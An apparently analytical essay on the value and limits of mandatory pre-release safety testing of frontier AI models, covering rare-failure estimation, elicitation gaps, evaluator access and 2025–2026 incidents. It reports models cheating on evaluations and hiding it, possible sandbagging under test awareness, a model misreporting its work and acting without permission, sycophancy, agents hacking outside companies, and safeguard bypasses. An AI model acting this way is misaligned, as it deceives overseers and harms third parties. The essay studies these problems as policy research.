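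How much protection a low failure rate gives depends on how the harm happens. If a model sometimes misleads its users, the damage grows with the number of times it does so. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one good answer and can keep asking. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of working, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, so a very low success rate is little obstacle to a patient attacker.

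Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests and five small models whose parameters anyone can download. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when they took only the answer it rated most likely, and at least once to 74% when they drew 10,000 answers to each request. Another AI model judged the answers. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests by mistake. But only 17.9% of the requests were flagged for Olmo-3-7B, so the judge was probably more accurate than that.

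### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

If a developer can't run enough prompts to see a rare failure, it could try to predict the failure from a smaller sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to do this. A prompt that produced a harmless answer still had some chance, p, of producing a harmful one. The researchers measure p for each prompt in the test and keep the ten highest values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these values will lie close to a straight line when −log(−log p) is plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line from a test of 1,000 prompts, for example, gives a forecast of how likely the worst prompt among 100,000 is to produce a harmful answer.

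In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of thousands on average, although the probabilities were mostly tiny. Errors of this size can change a release decision. In the invented case, a harm estimate ten times too low would put the $40 billion danger at $4 billion, and the developer would release the model even after an alarm.

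The method has only been tested under fairly easy conditions. The longest forecasts went from 100 prompts to about 100,000, while popular models answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues also drew their test prompts and their "deployment" prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failed attempts. For most of the work, they calculated the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling full answers took too much compute. This missed every other way of giving the same information.

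Angell and colleagues removed that last limitation for models whose parameters they could alter. They made an unsafe version of each model, sampled harmful answers from it, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the unsafe version. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate a harm rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that testing one prompt reveals little about the next. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance of answering a paraphrase that was not designed to trick it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a different method for estimating rare events, taken from physics, and proposes using its estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

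Outside evaluators often can't alter a model's parameters, but the method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* requires only sending prompts and reading the answers. They generate 1,000 prompts, keep the 100 with the most extreme answers, create variations of these whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeat. Each round reaches behaviour that is ten times rarer. With 3,700 prompts, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to a high level of reasoning, produces an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments) about 3.4 times in 10,000. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such answer, too few for a useful estimate.

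But length is convenient to measure, because every answer has one and the search can increase it step by step. The steps toward a working plan for a biological weapon are much less clear. Eshra and colleagues also used artificial prompts that a small language model helped to construct, and in their tests of open-weight models, using a different small model changed the estimate by up to a factor of 100. They describe the results as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of what happens in real use.

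OpenAI's approach uses real conversations instead of artificial prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove the last answer and have the unreleased model write a new one. They count how often the new model misbehaves, use that rate as a forecast, and check it against real use after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. That is far more accurate than the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, but the behaviour being forecast is much more common. The method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

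Some of that accuracy arises because misbehaviour rates often change little between models. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual figure was 35.2.

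The same behaviour served as a rough positive control. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later reconstruction showed that the simulation would have revealed it before release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 90% chance of never appearing in a simulation of one million. Choosing riskier conversations and correcting for that selection could make rarer failures detectable. Williams and colleagues warn that even this would miss a danger from a new ability if the old conversations never prompt the model to use it.

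## How far do tests fall short of what a model can do?

Using more prompts reduces sampling error but can't make up for a badly designed test. If a model needs a day of computing to break into a network, testers who stop every attempt after an hour will see only failures, however many attempts they make. Their test would be less sensitive than they think, and they couldn't tell this from the results.

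### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

One confirmed success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might still succeed with different prompts, better tools or more computing time. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through these means and through fine-tuning, which is extra training on chosen examples. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what someone with more skill, time or money could get it to do.

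According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, a claim about a model's ability that omits how testers elicited it is only a claim about a testing configuration. At least one developer accepts this point in its safety framework, which describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

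Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned this idea into a formal model. They place all dangers on a single scale and suppose that each test looks for one level of danger. Tests for levels that the AI system hasn't reached always come back clean, and tests for levels it has reached sometimes do. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds. If y is the system's true level, y* is the threshold that worries the regulator and r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u, then:

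chance of missing the crossing = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

Only tests aimed at levels between the threshold and the system's true level help detect that the system has crossed the threshold. In one of the paper's illustrations, the threshold is at level 5 and the system is at level 10. The figures match a detection rate of 0.5 per level, so the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−2.5), or 8%. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests, the chance rises to e^(−0.9), or 41%.

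The same formula suggests that a single figure for sensitivity can mislead. With a constant rate of 0.5, the tests would catch 92% of models at level 10 but only 39% of those at level 6, which have just crossed the threshold. A test that works well on an extremely dangerous reference model could therefore miss most borderline models. These numbers are illustrative, and the single scale is a big simplification, since a model can be excellent at hacking and poor at virology.

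### Too little computing time

On long tasks, models use tokens to write out their reasoning, run commands and check the results, and testers usually cap the total. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by UK AISI, raised the caps to find out what tests miss under the usual ones. The researchers gave six models five attempts at each task in five public benchmarks, under each of two conditions, and added earlier results from two sets of cyberattack tests.

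Raising the token budget from the usual published level to the larger one increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert academic questions. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result uses only 12 problems. More tokens made almost no difference on HealthBench, which tests medical reasoning.

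The two software benchmarks also gained little, 0.3 and 1.3 points, but evaluators already run those with up to 16 million and 7.3 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the token budget rises from one million to ten million. The two findings are compatible because the size of the gain depends on how large the budget was to begin with.

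Cyberattack tests matter more for a mandate, and with the usual token limits they greatly understate what models can do. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports work done with the evaluation firm Irregular, found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than normal. The models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

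UK AISI also estimates the longest cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. For the best models, this was roughly two hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. UK AISI uses the lower cap for its published trend to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what frontier models can do. An official who read the trend as a limit would underestimate the length of task the best models can complete by a factor of about seven.

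The problem gets worse as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Longer tasks also need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest ones first. One UK AISI test simulates a network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test with a fixed cap could become less sensitive from one generation of models to the next, even if the test itself stays the same.

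Computing time is fairly cheap, though. With a cap of 50 million tokens, UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. If that average held for all 71 tasks in its cyber suite, five attempts at each would cost about $3,550. In the invented case, with a 1% prior, one extra percentage point of sensitivity is worth $3.9 million. Even if a newer model cost a hundred times as much to run, it would make little sense to limit tokens to save money. But success rates rise by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last, and someone still has to check the results.

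A very generous test can also overstate the danger. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and counted the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it did not. Someone attacking a network usually finds out quickly whether the attack has worked, but someone following instructions for growing a pathogen may not find out for weeks, so the test without feedback is probably the better guide to the pathogen risk.

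### Weak prompts and tools

A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work, for example by making it write a plan first. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using 139 general-assistant tasks with three attempts at each, and published the study plan before collecting the data. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs that failed because of a software fault, and counting them as wrong answers reduces the difference to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points.

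Among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The comparison is flawed because the simplest scaffold came with a different web tool from the other two. Still, earlier work cited by Starace points the same way. Pimpale and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with more.

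Effects were much smaller in other comparisons. METR (2026) tested whether models do worse in its general-purpose scaffolds than in Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. Neither product did significantly better. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code came out ahead for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex came out ahead for GPT-5 in 14.5%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found differences of at most 8 percentage points in the share of coding tasks that a model solved.

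However, the same paper found that some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Under a tight token cap, an inefficient scaffold would run out first, and a difference in token use would look like a difference in ability. For coding, a simple scaffold with a large token budget may be good enough. This may not carry over to biological weapons, where an important test is whether novices do better with the model's help, and the results depend on the novices' training and patience as well as the software.

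### What outside evaluators get to see, and for how long

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets them inspect and change everything inside the model.

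Black-box evaluators can't learn which abilities a little extra training would bring out, even when they have a version of the model that doesn't refuse. This matters most for models that anyone will be able to download, because users can then do that training themselves. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, and cite work in which altering a model's internals uncovered abilities that prompting had missed. They classify levels of access but do not measure how many additional dangerous models each level would catch.

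They suggest that black-box access with little background information might be enough for a minor update. They consider white-box access suitable when a release decision depends on the result, among other cases. By that standard, a mandate that can stop a release should come with the deepest access. Such access could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model, but evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises or through controlled connections.

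Evaluators also need time. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build scaffolds for the particular model or repeat runs that failed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that automated tests are quick but often give an incomplete picture, while expert attacks and trials with human participants take longer and provide better evidence. A short window therefore pushes evaluators towards automated tests.

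Actual windows have mostly been short, judging by the periods that miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected from developers' and evaluators' reports:

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
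| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

An AI model did much of the research for this list, with spot checks by hand. The list leaves out releases for which nobody disclosed a period, and it may not represent the industry as a whole. Charnock and colleagues give the same figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

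When the testing window is short, an evaluator may give no result rather than a falsely clean one. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, a private evaluator, declined to give any formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. Declining was at least honest, but it left the developer with no information from that evaluator.

The NSA's 30-day review under the American AI Security Act would include 20 to 22 weekdays, which would just about meet the European minimum. For several of the models in the table, this would have been a large increase in testing time. The developer's training and test records could also help the NSA avoid spending the first week working out what to test.

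### Gains found after release

The elicitation gap can grow after a model's release even if its parameters never change. Users build better scaffolds, and UK AISI points out that as tokens get cheaper, more people can afford large budgets. FrontierMath's first published set-up allowed 100,000 tokens, and later ones allowed a million. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models were generally still improving at ten million, a hundred times the original limit.

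Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend stating the assumptions behind each finding and letting the finding lapse when those assumptions stop being true. Under a testing mandate, a clean result could specify the token budget, scaffold and depth of access, and the law could require a new test once attackers can easily do better. That would work for a model that runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can still restrict it. After an open release, a new test could warn people, but the developer couldn't withdraw the model.

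### Models that cheat, and models that recognise a test

A test score can also be too high because the model cheats, as METR (2026) found in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

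METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

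Neither scoring rule gives a true lower or upper limit. A model that cheated on a task might have solved it if it had been unable to cheat, and finding hidden source code is a useful skill for an attacker. The tests also have a ceiling, since only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat on some of its cyber tests. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. UK AISI catches cheating by having another AI model read the records and by reviewing them by hand, which delays its results.

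Deliberate underperformance is probably harder to catch than cheating, which leaves a record of what the model did. A model that hides an ability gives a wrong answer, as a model without the ability would. A model might do this if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. METR observed substantial evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol but did not publish a rate. Counting how often a model writes that it may be in a test gives only a minimum, because it may recognise a test without writing so. A model that recognises a test may also try as hard as usual, so awareness doesn't show that it is holding back.

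Testers could get better evidence by changing the cues that make a test look like a test and seeing whether performance changes, or by fine-tuning the model to bring out an ability it may be hiding. Fine-tuning requires at least grey-box access. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR said it might worry more about a later model with fewer visible problems, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It added that an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation can't rule out this possibility.

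In the invented case, if half of the dangerous models that the test would otherwise catch recognised the test and hid their abilities, its sensitivity would fall from 60% to 30%. The loss may be concentrated among the most dangerous models, where Bova and colleagues expect that incentives to underperform will weaken tests most.

### When an overrated test does harm

Suppose the prior in the invented case is 5% instead of 1%, with everything else unchanged. That is above the break-even point of 2.5%, so a regulator without a test would hold the model. A regulator who believes the test has a sensitivity of 60% would calculate that a clean result lowers the probability of danger to 2.2%, and would release the model.

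In 90.25% of cases the model is safe and passes, which saves the $1 billion cost of holding it. In 2% of cases it is dangerous and passes anyway, which costs $39 billion more than holding it would. The regulator's expected gain from this is $902.5 million − $780 million = $122.5 million per model, before the costs of testing and delay.

If the sensitivity is really 30%, 3.5% of models are dangerous and pass the test, and the expected loss from them rises to $1.365 billion. The policy then loses $462.5 million per model compared with holding every model without testing. It would have been better to keep holding a model after a clean result, because the probability that it is dangerous would still be 3.7%.

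The table compares this policy with the original case, in which the prior is 1% and the developer holds a model only after an alarm. All the figures are invented and leave out the cost of testing.

| Real sensitivity | Prior 1%: hold after an alarm | Prior 5%: release after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +$184.5 million | +$122.5 million |
| 50% | +$145.5 million | −$72.5 million |
| 40% | +$106.5 million | −$267.5 million |
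| 30% | +$67.5 million | −$462.5 million |

At a prior of 1%, the developer would have released the model anyway, so an overrated test catches fewer dangerous models than people hoped. It could still do harm if the developer dropped other precautions because of the clean result, or if the test cost more than it was worth. At a prior of 5%, the developer releases the model only because of the clean result, and the policy loses money if the real sensitivity is below about 53.7%, only six points lower than the regulator believed.

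The regulator can avoid this mistake without knowing the exact sensitivity. With everything else fixed, the gain depends only on the average of the sensitivities the regulator considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. If there is more than about a 21% chance that the sensitivity is 30% instead of 60%, the average falls below 53.7% and the better choice is to hold the model even after a clean result. The test would then be worthless until someone improved it or showed that it was sensitive enough.

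The pattern of results would not reveal the mistake quickly. A test with 60% sensitivity would raise an alarm for 7.75% of these invented models, and a test with 30% sensitivity for 6.25%. The expected difference is one or two alarms per 100 models. A positive control could reveal the mistake much sooner.

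## Do test results change decisions, and how much harm can they reach?

In the invented case, the developer holds back the model after every alarm, and doing so prevents all $40 billion of harm. Events in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about both assumptions, although much of it comes from companies describing their own conduct.

### What developers changed

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer and use websites for its user. UK AISI had started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. In response, OpenAI fixed the product, changed how it enforced its rules and retrained its filters, and UK AISI then attacked the new version. OpenAI's network of biosafety researchers made another 110 attempts,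 16 of which exceeded the company's risk thresholds, and VentureBeat reports that engineers made fixes before launch.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent, but it made its main contribution after the launch, when it found two security flaws in the version already in public use. Its team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. Then they combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

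This result clearly changed something, but a duty to test before release might not have produced it. The repair also cost little, unlike the one in the invented case. Without a test, the developer can't fix a flaw it hasn't found, so it can only release the product with the flaw or not release it. If a fix in the invented case cost $10 million instead of $1 billion, the test would be worth about $239 million instead of $184.5 million, because false alarms would cost almost nothing.

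Other results changed who could use a model. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and OpenAI restricted part of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, after internal evaluations, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI added safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It released Astra in September but limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

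The clearest case of a test stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. According to the Journal's article, republished by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was also more capable and less "lazy". OpenAI dropped the launch a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products.

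OpenAI could not have predicted this from the previous model. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The next version did not continue that improvement, and it took a new test to find out.

No law required any of these tests or the responses to them, so they belong in the baseline rather than among the benefits of a mandate. They are also a biased sample, because companies have much more reason to publicise results they acted on than results they ignored. CAISI hasn't said how many of its 40-odd evaluations led to a change, so outsiders can't work out from these cases how often that happens.

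The baseline level of voluntary testing may also depend on the threat of regulation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four outside evaluators deep access to its internal systems, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord. If companies test voluntarily to avoid a law, they might test less after a government rules one out.

### A miss and a probable false alarm

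On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's release process had included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good.

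The formal tests missed the problem, and the company overruled the people who had partly noticed it. A mandate limited to cyberattacks and weapons wouldn't have helped with the first failure, because it wouldn't require tests for flattery. It would have helped with the second only if the law counted an expert's unease as an alarm, a definition so loose that it would produce many false alarms.

The best-documented possible false alarm involved Claude Fable 5. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released it with strong safeguards and released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners only. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

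The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

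Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but others agreed with at least part of it. A cybersecurity executive who saw the findings told Fortune (2026) that the research wasn't aimed at offensive use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a coalition of security experts also argued that weaker models had the same problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government hasn't published its order. Outsiders therefore can't check what else officials knew.

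The safeguards did fail, but for the release decision the alarm was false, because keeping Fable 5 off the market would have prevented very little harm if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. The government lifted the controls after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming, so the alarm continued to inconvenience users after the model came back.

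### CAISI's influence on US decisions

CAISI, a government evaluator, had the chance to inform the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that it was only peripherally involved. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request to restrict GPT-5.6 came from two White House offices.

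Transformer also notes that the developers' safety reports on these models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. But the comparison may understate CAISI's work, because some of its testing is classified and the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June.

Other reports give CAISI a larger role in lifting the restrictions. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 after CAISI did more testing and OpenAI's experts met with officials. Anthropic writes that CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* places this review before the US lifted the controls.

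A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had neither needed nor received permission. This is hard to reconcile with a Tom's Hardware report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Sam Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

These accounts are compatible if CAISI's results mattered little when officials imposed the restrictions and somewhat more when they lifted them. Similarly, in the invented case, the test's value comes from clean results when the prior is above 2.5%. But officials might have lifted the restrictions at the same time without any test. Transformer reports that the treasury secretary and the president's chief of staff were already pressing the Commerce Department to help restore access. If their pressure would have been enough, CAISI's clean result had no value for that decision, however accurate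 it was.

According to Transformer, nobody in the government or at the companies currently has a legal duty to listen to CAISI's evaluators, and giving CAISI more staff wouldn't change that. A mandate could create such a duty by specifying which official decides and requiring that official to explain any departure from the evaluators' findings.

### Harm before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing just before release comes too late for some of the largest risks. Crash tests work for cars because an unsold car rarely hurts the public. An unreleased AI model could cause harm if someone stole its parameters, if employees misused it, or if the model itself pursued goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company.

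Delaying release prevents none of this if the company keeps using the model internally. The risk of theft remains even if the company stops all use, as long as it still has the parameters. METR still describes testing before release as probably necessary, and agrees that it can prevent many harms by outside users, including cybercrime and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

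METR was mostly reasoning about what could happen, but by autumn 2026 there were actual cases. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. In August, Meta reported that its Muse model had hacked another company after a configuration error during testing gave it internet access.

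Google took longer to disclose that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed the break-ins only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Other incidents may well remain undisclosed.

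Testing by a government institute carries the same risk. UK AISI ran one simulated hacking exercise 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, The News reports. In the worst of these, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a person to approve it. UK AISI found no real-world harm. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the open internet, which may have contributed to the unsanctioned actions.

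A release test would have come too late to prevent these incidents. Some of the models involved would never have had one, since many of the publicly known incidents at OpenAI involved internal models the company never planned to release, according to the Wall Street Journal. In a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, concluded that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm".

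The evidence supports METR's claim better than Hobbhahn's. It shows that autonomous agents can do harm before release, and that this happened at four large developers within a few months, but not that most of the expected harm occurs before release. The reported damage was far below the billions of dollars in the hypothetical case, and the incidents came from exercises in which testers had asked the models to hack something. None involved stolen parameters or a malicious employee. Someone outside the company who wants help with a biological weapon still needs access to a model, and usually gets it through a release.

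The share of harm that a release test could prevent therefore depends on the kind of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the $40 billion in harm would come from misuse by outsiders and half from the model acting on its own. If 80% of the misuse harm and 20% of the other harm came through the release, the release would account for half of the total. A regulator who expected mainly misuse would have a much stronger case for a release test than one who expected mainly uncontrolled agents.

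The incidents also changed decisions, arguably more than most test results did. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, tightened its security and monitoring, and kept a large training run on hold until 28 August. The information that prompted these decisions came from an accident that harmed Hugging Face. A mandate that required more hacking tests without requiring secure places to run them could cause more such accidents.

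### Later modification and other models

A test before release can also miss harm because the model changes afterwards. The law can require another test when the developer changes the model, but users who can download its weights can remove the safeguards or train it further, and nobody has to tell the regulator. In 2025, OpenAI delayed its first downloadable model in years for extra safety tests because, Sam Altman said, "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

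Holding back such a model would also prevent the later harm, so testing fails to prevent it only if the model passes because only the unmodified version was tested. Like weak elicitation, this makes the test less sensitive, and fine-tuning the model before the test can recover some of that sensitivity.

Models outside the mandate also limit how much harm it can prevent. Even if a test correctly identifies a dangerous American model and the developer holds it back, an attacker can use a foreign one instead. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the gap between US and Chinese models at generally six to 12 months. If a dangerous American model would do harm at a steady rate over two years, and an equally dangerous foreign model appeared after that gap and did harm at the same rate, holding back the American model would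 prevent only a quarter to a half of the two-year total. It would prevent more if defenders used the extra months to fix vulnerable systems, or if the foreign developer also held its model back.

### The effect on the test's value

In the invented case, the developer pays the same $1 billion to hold a model whether this prevents all of the harm or only a part. The test's value therefore falls faster than the share of harm that it can prevent:

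value of the test = share within reach × $240 million − $55.5 million

The $240 million is the expected harm from dangerous models that the test catches (1% × 60% × $40 billion). The $55.5 million is the average cost of holding models after alarms, most of it for models that are actually safe. These are the results for four shares, before the costs of testing and delay:

| Share of the harm that a hold prevents | Value of the invented test |
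|---|---|
| 100% | $184.5 million |
| 75% | $124.5 million |
| 50% | $64.5 million |
| 25% | $4.5 million |

If only half of the harm would come through the release, the test loses about two thirds of its value. If decision-makers also ignored half of the alarms at random, the remaining value would halve, to about $32 million. In the two-year example, if a foreign model arrived after six months, the test would be worth only $4.5 million, and even modest testing costs could cancel that out.

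### Testing before internal use

A mandate can apply before a model is released. METR recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted much of its argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. In November 2026, Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments before training or internal deployment, and for regulators to have the power to block either.

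Companies have already adopted some of this voluntarily. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before it is released to the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. A mandate could require an outside test during such a waiting period without adding to the delay.

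However, internal standards may be lower. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users (quoted in Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). Some difference is reasonable, because a company can watch its own employees' use more closely than the public's. But a model that fails the release test may still be used inside the company, where METR's three risks arise.

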